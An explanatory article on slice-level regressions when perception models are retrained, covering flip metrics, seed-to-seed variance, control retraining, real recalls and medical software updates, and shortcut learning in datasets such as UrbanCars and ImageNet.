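# Slice-level regressions when retraining perception models to fix known weaknesses

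## What is a slice-level regression, and why can the average hide it?

A perception model is a program that turns a recording from a camera or other sensor into a description of what the sensor picked up. A classifier, given a chest X-ray, might output a score for how strongly the image suggests tuberculosis. A detector, given a frame from a car's camera, outputs a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Other software or a person then acts on the output, for example by braking the car or ordering a laboratory test.

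Developers train a perception model on labelled examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output mostly agrees with the labels. A model can do well on these examples and badly on others, so developers measure its performance on labelled examples kept out of training, called the held-out test set. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* that teams typically choose this set to resemble the conditions the model will meet, but that how closely it does so varies a lot in practice.

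A detector's rectangle will never match the annotator's exactly, so an object usually counts as detected if the two rectangles' "intersection over union" reaches some threshold. This ratio is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Recall is the number of detected objects divided by the number of objects in the test set. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a face-detection dataset annotated for fairness evaluation, uses recall and also computes it separately for the faces in each group. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that covered the whole road in rectangles could score perfectly. Teams therefore count false detections too.

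A slice, which some papers call a subgroup, is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as pedestrians in rain. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for repairing image classifiers, defines it formally. Each image has a value for each of several attributes, such as hair colour, lighting and background, and a slice is the set of images with a given combination of values. *SafeFix* looks for slices that are rare and on which the model does badly. In its illustration, 3% of the photos show people with red hair, and the model is right on 60% of those, compared with 85% overall. A weak slice is one on which a model does clearly worse than its average, whether or not the slice is rare.

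Slices can be very specific. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared eight pedestrian detectors by the position of the pedestrian's legs and elbows, the direction the body faced, and which joints were hidden. Nobody can label every property that might matter, so a table of slice scores covers only the slices somebody thought to define.

Once a team has found a weak slice, the natural response is to collect or generate more examples of it and retrain the model, either from scratch or from the old weights, which is called fine-tuning. But the same weights also handle every other input, and ordinary training does not confine the change to the weak slice. Xu and colleagues object that AdaVision, an earlier repair tool, can make a model worse on images it used to handle well by fine-tuning it on images it got wrong.

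A slice-level regression is a drop in performance on a slice from the old model (the version in use) to the new model (the version meant to replace it), regardless of how the average changes. "Regression" is used here as in software engineering, where it means that something that worked in one version works less well, or not at all, in the next. It does not refer to the statistical method of fitting a relationship to data.

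### A pedestrian detector, before and after

Suppose a team retrains a pedestrian detector that is weak at night, adding more night images, and tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 pedestrians. To keep the arithmetic simple, each pedestrian belongs to exactly one of four slices. Real slices overlap, since a wheelchair user can also be out in the rain at night.

| Slice | Pedestrians | Old model detects | New model detects | Recall, old | Recall, new |
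|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daytime | 8,400 | 8,064 | 8,064 | 96% | 96% |
| Night | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 80% | 90% |
| Rain | 500 | 450 | 440 | 90% | 88% |
| Wheelchair users | 100 | 85 | 75 | 85% | 75% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,399 | 9,479 | 93.99% | 94.79% |

The retraining raised night recall by ten points, as intended, and overall recall by 0.8. But recall fell by ten points on wheelchair users and by two in rain. The set has only 100 wheelchair users, so some of that drop could be chance, but a reader who looks only at the bottom row would not see either drop.

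The average hides the loss because it weights each slice by its size. A ten-point change on the night slice moves the total by one point, while the same change on wheelchair users moves it by a tenth of a point. Even if the new model missed all 100 wheelchair users, it would still detect 9,404 pedestrians, five more than the old model. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) make the general point in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that an average can rise while any one of its slices gets worse.

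If all four slices count equally instead, the old model averages 87.75% and the new one 87.25%, so the update lowers the average slightly. Neither weighting is correct in general. The size-weighted average is the right one for estimating how many pedestrians the detector will miss in total, provided the mix in the test set matches the mix on the street. It is close to useless for estimating how often the detector will miss people in wheelchairs.

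Engineers often call this kind of problem "whack-a-mole", after the arcade game in which knocking down one mole brings up another. The name covers three patterns that are worth distinguishing because a check that catches one can miss another.

### Another slice gets worse

The wheelchair users were one example of this, and Srivastava and colleagues produced a much more severe one with a model that reads single characters. They trained the old version on a small, clean set of images. They trained the new version on the full set, which was five times as large, after swapping a quarter of the labels between "o" and "0" and between "i" and "l". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit "0" and from 77% to 17% on the lower-case "l". It also fell from 79% to 21% on the capital "Z", whose labels had not been changed. Because the researchers introduced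 the errors themselves, the experiment can't show how often such drops occur. It does show that a 13-point overall gain can hide a 79-point drop on one character, and that mislabeling some characters can reduce accuracy on others.

They also calculated how the update would affect a fraud check that relies on the model. Their imagined company reads receipts with the model and checks the text against a list of spoofed names such as "Nlke" and "G00gle". The update improves the model's average accuracy, but based on its accuracy on each character, the chance of misreading "Nlke" would rise from 55% to 86%, making the fraud check worse.

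A vehicle has many such dependencies, and some of them can trigger the brakes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a recall of Tesla cars in which a communication fault made the video networks on one chip run inconsistently. The networks could then output negative velocities for other vehicles, which could trigger automatic emergency braking. This software fault was unrelated to retraining, but it shows how directly a wrong perception output can lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

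A later recall involved Waymo, a robotaxi company whose driverless cars already had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions led the software to classify a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. This behaviour appeared only with the update. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The filing contains no accuracy figures for either prediction method, so it is evidence that changing the predictions broke features that relied on them, but not that a rising average hid a loss.

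In a medical device, the component that depends on the model can be as simple as a cut-off score. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a commercial tuberculosis program on X-rays of 2,708 people from a screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City. The newer version raised the usual summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), from 0.76 to 0.78. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. But a screening programme uses one fixed score above which people are sent for a laboratory test. At the cut-off that suited the old version, the new one correctly cleared only 23.1% of the people without tuberculosis, compared with 45.8% for the old one. Laboratory testing would have increased by 36% to find 7%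 more cases. With a new cut-off the two versions performed about the same, but users would have had to know that the cut-off needed changing.

People adapt to a model too. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a 95% accurate program on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate program whose errors fall on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting it on them. In the paper's experiment, online workers judged 150 objects with help from an AI adviser. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, accepting wrong advice cost sixteen, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. The adviser was right 80% of the time at first and failed on a simple slice, such as blue squares, that workers could learn to recognise. Halfway through, its accuracy rose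 to 85%. When the update introduced errors on objects the adviser had previously got right, workers did worse than they would have without the update, until they learned the new pattern of failure. The game was deliberately artificial, with a steep penalty for misplaced trust, but a driver supervising a partly automated car faces a steeper penalty and gets far less practice at spotting failures.

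An update need not make any slice worse. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict complications after surgery across 1.7 million operations. These models use patient records, so they are not perception models. Updates aimed at the whole population sometimes widened the gaps between patient groups, sometimes narrowed them and sometimes left them unchanged. A wider gap is not necessarily a regression, because both groups can improve at different rates.

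### An old failure returns

Suppose an earlier version of the detector in the table had found only 75 of the 100 wheelchair users, and the team had retrained it specifically to reach 85. The table would look the same, but the drop in its last slice would mean that an earlier fix had been undone. Telling this pattern from the previous one requires knowing the model's history.

The history matters because people may drop precautions once a weakness is fixed. A carmaker that has fixed night detection may lift its speed limit on automated driving after dark. A hospital may stop double-checking the kind of scan its model used to get wrong. If the failure then returns, those precautions are no longer in place.

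A similar rise and fall occurred in medical software. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three successive versions of another tuberculosis program on X-rays from a screening project in rural South Africa, where laboratory tests had confirmed the disease in 99 people. At a fixed cut-off of 40, version 5 missed 20 of them, version 6 missed 11 and version 7 missed 33. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.79 to 0.80. No one had set out to repair a particular slice. The developer's scoring scale had shifted between versions, and a lower cut-off brought version 7 back to the level of version 5. But a clinic that installed each update and kept its cut-off at 40 would have detected nine more cases with version 6, then 22 fewer with version 7.

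A failure can also return gradually over several updates. Suppose a team allows no update to lower recall on any slice by more than two points. Five consecutive updates could each lower recall on wheelchair users by two points, taking it from 85% to 75% without breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues warn about this accumulation and suggest, as one remedy, comparing every release with a fixed reference model as well as with its predecessor.

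### Errors move while the slice scores stay level

In the ordinary-daytime row of the table, the old and new models each detect 8,064 people and miss 336. They may miss the same 336, or the new model may miss 336 people whom the old one detected and detect all those whom the old one missed. The row is identical either way. An input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. When a slice has equal numbers of each, its score doesn't change.

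Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found almost exactly this in a commercial product. They ran an old and a new version of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. Among cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, the share with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The harder slice was the 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening round had ended without finding them. The old version gave 90 of these the top score and the new version gave 89, but 23 cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it. Even among the cancers caught at screening, 11 lost the top score, and both radiologists had seen at least intermediate suspicion in 3 of those.

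Even if a slice has the same number of misses before and after retraining, new errors can cause harm when people or other systems have adjusted to the old ones. A radiologist may have learned which kinds of shadow the program overlooks and now checks those with extra care. In a car, engineers may have tuned a filter to discard the old detector's habitual false alarms, such as those caused by reflections in shop windows, and the filter does nothing about false alarms that now come from somewhere else. A rule that protects every slice score doesn't prevent this harm because it doesn't track which inputs have different results, as Zhang and colleagues note of their own procedure. The change is easier to justify for a model that works alone, since the expected harm looks the same and somebody gained for everyone who lost. Srivastava and colleagues accept that where the stakes are low, it can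 be sensible to tolerate new errors in exchange for higher accuracy.

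## How are two versions compared, and how much do they differ by chance?

The Norwegian mammography researchers could count cancers moving in both directions because they ran the two versions on the same examinations and kept each result. Any team can start comparing an old and a new model the same way, by running both on one labelled test set and recording whether each model was right on each input. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts the inputs into four groups: both models correct, both wrong, positive flips and negative flips. Suppose the pedestrian detector retrained on night images gave these counts.

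| | New model detects | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model detects | 9,165 | 234 (negative flips) | 9,399 |
| Old model misses | 314 (positive flips) | 287 | 601 |
| Total | 9,479 | 521 | 10,000 |

Of the new model's 521 misses, 287 are people the old model also missed and 234 are people the old model detected. This split can't be worked out from the two recall figures, which give only the totals.

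### Five ways to summarise the four outcomes

The negative flip rate (NFR) is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test inputs, here 234 out of 10,000, or 2.34%. A model can't have more negative flips than errors, so a more accurate new model tends to have a lower NFR however its errors fall. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, therefore divide it by the rate to expect if the two models' errors were unrelated:

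relative NFR = NFR / (old accuracy × new error rate)

For the detector this is 0.0234 / (0.9399 × 0.0521), or about 48%, so there are roughly half as many negative flips as there would be if the two versions' errors were unrelated. Two models trained on the same data usually score below 100% because many of the same inputs are hard for both. Later work such as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) still reports both figures, since NFR alone doesn't account for differences in accuracy.

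Srivastava and colleagues use two other ratios. Backward trust compatibility (BTC) is the share of the old model's successes that the new model keeps (9,165 / 9,399, or 97.5%). Backward error compatibility (BEC) is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made (287 / 521, or 55%). In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used the same score as BTC to measure how well an update fits a user's experience of the old model. They found that the usual training algorithms did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks.

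All of these measures are calculated from the same 234 negative flips, using different denominators. BTC is 1 minus NFR divided by the old accuracy, and BEC is 1 minus NFR divided by the new error rate. A reader who has the two accuracies and any one of the measures can calculate the others to check published figures.

Churn is the share of inputs on which the two models give different outputs. The detector's churn is (234 + 314) / 10,000, or 5.48%. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) proposed the measure for teams that release a long series of models. In its example, a classifier improves from 90% to 91% accuracy. If the new classifier only corrects old errors, churn is 1%. If it corrects all the old errors but makes new ones on 9% of all inputs, churn is 19%. Measuring churn needs no labels, so a team can run both models on many unlabelled recordings and pay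 annotators only for the disagreements. At 1% churn, about ten labelled disagreements are enough to show that the new classifier is better, while at 19% it takes almost a thousand.

### What each measure misses, and why to compute it per slice

The same five measures for each slice look like this.

| Slice | Negative flips | Positive flips | NFR | Relative NFR | BTC | BEC | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
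| Ordinary daytime | 150 | 150 | 1.8% | 47% | 98.1% | 55% | 3.6% |
| Night | 40 | 140 | 4.0% | 50% | 95.0% | 60% | 18.0% |
| Rain | 30 | 20 | 6.0% | 56% | 93.3% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Wheelchair users | 14 | 4 | 14.0% | 66% | 83.5% | 44% | 18.0% |
| All | 234 | 314 | 2.3% | 48% | 97.5% | 55% | 5.5% |

An NFR for the whole test set hides regressions in small slices, just as average recall does. If the new model had missed all 85 wheelchair users whom the old one detected, the overall NFR would have risen only from 2.34% to 3.05%. BTC has the same weakness. In Srivastava and colleagues' character-reading experiment, overall BTC was 89%, but it was at most 11% on the digit "0", where accuracy collapsed.

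BTC also doesn't count the old errors that the new model corrected, and it can stay high when nearly all of the new model's errors are ones the old model didn't make, provided there are few of them. Srivastava and colleagues added BEC for this reason. But BEC can rise when a model gets worse. If the new detector had made the same 234 new errors and corrected none of the old detector's 601, it would miss 835 people, and its BEC would be 601 / 835, or 72% instead of 55%. BEC helps show whether people's existing workarounds still cover the errors, but it is a poor guide to whether an update is an improvement.

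Churn doesn't distinguish gains from losses. It is 18% both at night, where recall rose by ten points, and among wheelchair users, where recall fell by ten points. No measure in the table accounts for severity, so missing a pedestrian five metres ahead counts the same as missing one eighty metres ahead.

Flips can also come from slices that nobody has defined. Srivastava and colleagues showed this with a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They added training reviews and deliberately mislabelled some of those containing the word "comedy". At some levels of mislabelling, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies, so a team checking accuracy for each label would have approved the update. Comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. In the character-reading experiment, three of the 62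 characters accounted for 48% of the negative flips. Listing the negative flips and looking for what they have in common can therefore uncover a slice missing from the team's table.

A team can find some losses only by testing altered images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes what it calls robustness negative flips, where the new model still classifies an image correctly but has lost the old model's resistance to small, deliberately chosen alterations of it. The paper counts these separately from ordinary negative flips.

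### When has a detector got a pedestrian right?

Whether a detector has found a pedestrian depends on how much overlap, measured as intersection over union, the team requires between its box and the annotator's. *NIF* (2026), a method for refining a detector's boxes, reports scores at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75, as well as an average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A new model that draws looser boxes could lose many pedestrians at 0.75 and none at 0.50.

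The count of flips also depends on the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) shows a driving scene in which its detector finds two bicycles, with scores of 0.33 and 0.52, against a threshold of 0.3. If retraining lowered the 0.33 score by 0.04, that bicycle would become a negative flip even though the model had hardly changed.

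Retraining can also shift all the scores together, as happened between versions of the tuberculosis programs. It therefore makes sense to count flips twice, once at the current threshold and once at a threshold that gives the new model as many false alarms as the old one had. The first count shows what will happen if the threshold stays the same, and comparing it with the second shows how much of the change an adjustment could undo.

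A team has to count false alarms separately. NFR divides by the number of test inputs, and a detector's natural test inputs are the annotated pedestrians. A false alarm, such as a box around an empty patch of road, matches none of them, and there is no list of all the places where a detector rightly reported nothing. The team can instead count the false alarms that only the new model raises, per frame or per kilometre driven.

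Detection papers mostly report average precision (AP), which avoids choosing a confidence threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found. As the threshold falls, the detector finds more objects but usually raises more false alarms, and AP averages precision over the whole range of recall. AP is useful for ranking detectors, but it can rise while recall falls at the threshold a car uses, and it doesn't show which objects are newly found or missed.

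### Compatible embeddings are a different property

Engineers also use "backward compatible" to describe embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for an image so that similar images get similar lists. A face-recognition system stores one for each enrolled person and compares each new photo's list with these. A new model normally produces lists that the system can't compare with the old ones, so the operator has to process every stored photo again. Backward-compatible training produces a new model whose lists the system can compare with the stored ones.

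That saves work, but individual results can still get worse. Yan and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, twice and measured an NFR of 6.44% between the two models. With backward-compatible training for the second model, the NFR was 6.39%. Similarly, in text search, *RAGFlip* (2026) examined replacements for a keyword search method in 45 combinations of model, document collection and number of passages returned. In all 45, the replacement succeeded on more queries overall but failed on some that had worked before.

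### Training twice on the same data

That 6.44% came from two models with the same architecture and training data. Training usually starts from random weights, takes the examples in random order and often crops or mirrors images at random. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so a different seed leads to a different model.

Yan and colleagues also compared two copies of a much larger classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but they differed on 10.4% of those images. If half of these were negative flips, the NFR would be 5.2%. That estimate is too high if the 10.4% includes images that the two copies assigned to different wrong categories.

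In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a 76% accurate ImageNet classifier ten times and found that pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 15.2% of images. They disagreed on 5.9% of the images that a given run classified correctly and 44.8% of those it got wrong. These rates imply that about 4.5% of all images went from right to wrong between two runs (negative flips), another 4.5% went from wrong to right (positive flips), and both runs were wrong but chose different labels on the remaining 6.3%.

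Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation. In another experiment, Bhojanapalli and colleagues gave every run the same starting weights and the same images in the same order. The runs produced identical models on an ordinary processor, but on a graphics processor, which most teams use for training, tiny differences in the calculations made the weights diverge within 100 steps. The finished models disagreed on 3.7% of test images. Starting from the same pretrained model doesn't remove the variation either. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned one twice on photographs of plants and animals, the NFR between the two resulting models was 7.8%.

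Even very simple models vary from seed to seed. Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 pairs of logistic regression models, which just add up weighted inputs, to predict credit risk, using the same data but different seeds within each pair. Average accuracy was 70.5%, BTC was 94.5% and BEC was 78.3%. These figures don't quite fit together, since at that accuracy the BTC implies that 3.9% of applicants were negative flips and the BEC implies 6.4%. By either figure, changing only the seed gave several percent of applicants a newly wrong result. The affected applicants differed from pair to pair, and about 800 people, 40.5% of the test set, were a negative flip in at least one pair.

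Chance flips tend to fall on borderline inputs. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* examined models that estimate patients' risk and reported in 2026 that changed decisions cluster near the cut-off, including when only the seed differs. The credit models followed this pattern too, but Srivastava and colleagues found some flips on applicants for whom one of the models was highly confident. Low confidence is a useful warning sign, but a team that rechecked only low-confidence inputs would still miss some flips.

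An NFR is hard to interpret without a baseline from retraining the same model. When Yan and colleagues replaced their ResNet-18 with a larger network, ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.2% to 25.9%. The NFR was 4.9%, lower than the 6.4% from training the small network a second time. A team that saw only the 4.9% might blame the new architecture, even though retraining the old one produced more negative flips.

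### Slice scores vary more than averages

Chance gains and losses mostly cancel over a large test set, so average scores are fairly stable. *Order Matters* (2026) trained each of four object detectors with three seeds, and the standard deviation of AP was between 0.06 and 0.15 points. *NIF* reports at most 0.105 points over four seeds. Average scores alone understate how much the seed matters.

Scores for single classes can vary much more. Ahmed and colleagues trained a detector for LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, on the KITTI driving dataset three times, changing only the seed. AP for cars was 75.9, 76.3 and 75.3, while AP for pedestrians was 44.2, 41.9 and 44.9. Replacing the third model with the second would have lowered pedestrian AP by three points because of the seed alone.

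They then tested a sampling method that shows the detector more scenes containing rare objects, a fix a team might try on a weak slice. AP for cyclists, the rarest class, rose by 0.4 points with the first seed, fell by 2.7 with the second, and rose by 1.8 with the third. A team that trained once could have reported a successful repair or a regression, depending on the seed. Ahmed and colleagues suspect the small number of examples caused this variation, since the dataset has only 734 cyclists in 514 frames. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because without the new method, AP varied less between seeds for cyclists than for pedestrians.

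Results on medical images also vary between seeds. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a program that detects the parasite behind Chagas disease. Its recall ranged from 79.6% to 88.5% over five seeds. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, a 2026 evaluation of programs that outline polyps in endoscopy images, also used five seeds. The standard deviation of its overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.005 to 0.006 on the datasets used for training and 0.014 to 0.020 on two others. If that pattern is general, a single training run will be least reliable on the slices least like the training data.

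*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds, starting from identical weights each time. On test recordings similar to the training data, the error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points between seeds. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst. In a third collection, which records speakers' ethnicity, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

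When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the confidence interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds barely changed. More test data gives a better estimate of how one model does on a slice. It doesn't help predict how the next training run will do. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech instead of 460 reduced the seed's effect on most group comparisons, though the seed still mattered for some.

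This instability was already known for classifiers. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh et al., 2023) found that measures of fairness between groups varied widely from one training run to another, mainly because of the order of the training examples. Fairness also varied about as much between successive passes through the data within one run as it did between separate runs. A team that can't train the model ten times could therefore save it after each late pass and get a rough idea of how much its slice scores vary by chance.

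### Retraining the old version as a control

To find out whether an update caused a regression, a team needs to know how much the slice's score would have changed without the update. It can measure this by training the old version several more times on the old data with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran into this problem while fine-tuning a language model, and found that the variation from training was about twice the sampling error that people usually quote.

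If a method's score has standard deviation σ across runs, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation √2 × σ. With roughly normal scores, two runs of the same method differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ, only 5% of the time. *LUMA* (2026), a benchmark for models that label every pixel of an image, reports that this limit ranges from 0.3 to 1.4 points depending on the dataset. For the LiDAR detector, the formula gives about 1.3 points for cars and 4.3 for pedestrians. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, so the limit for pedestrians could easily be two points higher or lower. Even so, a single tolerance for every class would be either too strict for pedestrians or too loose for cars.

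With small training sets, the limit can be so wide that a team can learn very little from a single run. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a detector to several small datasets with three seeds each, and the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score. On a set of lacrosse photographs, the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. The paper suggests treating differences below about one point as ties, but that threshold looks far too low for the lacrosse photographs.

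Recall on wheelchair users fell from 85% to 75%. Suppose five more trainings of the old version give 78%, 81%, 82%, 84% and 86%. The model in use was then a fairly lucky run, which explains part of the ten-point drop. This is likely to be common, because teams often train several models and release the best. The 75% is still below all five, so the night images may also have contributed. The next step is to train the new version several times too. If its recall stays between 73% and 78%, the update is probably causing the drop, and the team has to change the data or the training method. If it ranges from 75% to 86%, this run was unlucky and another seed may be enough.

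Flips need the same control, because changing the seed can turn a net gain into a net loss. *Phantom Gains* (2026) trained a language model on its own majority-vote answers in three runs with different seeds, and tested it on the same 175 problems after each run. After the first run, the model solved 20 problems it had previously failed and failed 11 it had previously solved. It gained 19 and lost 29 in the second run, and gained 18 and lost 24 in the third.

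Retraining on unchanged data is the minimum control. An update usually adds images, and a different sample of images changes a model even if it comes from the same source. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) distinguishes this churn from the churn that seeds cause. A stricter control for the night update would add the same number of ordinary images, chosen at random. If wheelchair recall fell just as far, the drop would not be specific to the night images.

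A control helps to find the cause of a drop, but it doesn't make the drop acceptable. The car will run one particular model, and if that model misses more wheelchair users, the danger to them is the same whether the night images or the seed caused it. The release decision depends on how well the test set represents the people on the street, which requires enough examples and a suitable significance test. Training more models can also mislead a team that picks the one with the highest wheelchair recall. With only 100 wheelchair users in the test set, the team will pick a model partly because it happened to suit those 100 people, so it needs to check the model on others before trusting the score.

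## Can removing one shortcut strengthen another?

If the control runs show that the night images did cause the drop among wheelchair users, they did so even though the team's pictures of wheelchair users stayed the same. Changing the mix of the training data could be enough to cause the drop. Another possibility is that the old detector found some wheelchair users with help from a cue that the night images taught it to ignore. For example, if most pedestrians in the daytime photos stand near zebra crossings, the detector learns that stripes on the road make a pedestrian more likely. This can lift people whose outline it barely recognizes above the detection threshold. The stripes are too dark to see in the night images, so retraining weakens the cue. Someone walking upright still scores above the threshold, but someone in a wheelchair no longer does.

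The stripes are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists several from hospitals. Chest tubes treat collapsed lungs, so a model can "diagnose" the condition by detecting the tube. Doctors circle suspicious moles in ink and lay rulers beside them, so a model can learn to rely on the ink and rulers. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates shortcuts that exist in the world, such as water behind ducks, from those that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear on only one kind of bird.

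### Why training moves on to the next cue

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. If that probability is p, then in a simple linear classifier each image changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the background of a car photo is already enough for p = 0.95. The photo's updates to the weights for every other cue are then scaled by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 if the model were guessing between two labels. The cues a model learns first therefore slow its learning of the rest. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect and gives a small example in which suppressing the dominant feature lets the other one grow.

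Suppose a team penalises the model for using the background. The probability p falls, 1 − p rises, and training more strongly reinforces every remaining cue that predicts the label. The penalty doesn't favour the shape of the car over the fire hydrant next to it, and the hydrant may be easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a small two-layer network that a simple shortcut competes with a more complicated genuine signal and eventually suppresses it.

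### UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to test what happens when one of two shortcuts in the training data is removed. Each image combines a car in the middle, a background scene and an object to the car's right, all taken from other photo collections. The model must classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as field roads, and country objects, such as cows, in the same proportions.

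The two cues are independent for a given type of car, so both are usual in 90.25% of training images (0.95 × 0.95). The background alone is unusual in 4.75%, the object alone in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of each combination.

Standard training gave 97.6% accuracy with the four combinations weighted as in the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual, 11.2 points lower when only the object was unusual, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

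The researchers then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which sorts training images into groups by label and shortcut, such as trucks in alleys, and minimises the training loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average. It therefore needs shortcut labels for the training images. When the labels covered only backgrounds, the background loss shrank from 15.3 points to 4.2, but the object loss grew from 11.2 to 26.9. When they covered only objects, the object loss shrank to 0.5, but the background loss grew to 31.4. With labels for both, the background loss was 10.9 and the object loss was 3.6.

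The trade results from the dataset's design. With background labels only, the worst groups are cars on unusual backgrounds. The background is misleading in all of those images, but the object still matches the car in 95% of them, so relying on the object is an easy way to lower the loss on those groups.

Li and colleagues measure each drop in accuracy against the model's own overall accuracy, which differs between models. Accuracy on each slice, calculated from their figures, shows more directly what a user would notice. The last row is their method, Last Layer Ensemble, explained below.

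| Training method | Both cues usual | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 97.5% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 92.4% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

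Using background labels lowers accuracy on cars with an unusual object by 17 points. The plain average of the four slices rises from 74.1% to 74.6%, so a team that checked only that average would see a small improvement. The shrinking losses in the fourth row also overstate the benefit of using both sets of labels. Accuracy on cars with an unusual background falls from 82.3% to 80.7%, and accuracy on ordinary images falls by almost seven points. Nearly all the gain is on images where both cues are unusual.

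A team without labels can try to infer them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly, assumes that its errors come from shortcuts, and gives the images it got wrong extra weight in a second training. On UrbanCars, the result depended on the length of the first training. After one pass through the data, the model's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. With one pass, JTT cut the background loss to 8.1 points but raised the object loss to 13.3. With two, it cut the object loss to 5.3 but raised the background loss to 23.3. CutMix, a general-purpose technique that pastes patches of one training image into another, nearly tripled the background loss to 45 points.

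### A watermark in ImageNet

Besides the shortcuts they planted in UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found one already present in ImageNet. Many ImageNet training photos labelled "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton photos in the validation set has one, and a standard ResNet-50 classifier gets only 48% of those right, compared with 76% across all classes. The researchers made a test set, ImageNet-W, by laying a similar watermark over every validation image. On this set, the classifier's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average drop over a range of models was 10.7 points, and even models pretrained on billions of images lost accuracy.

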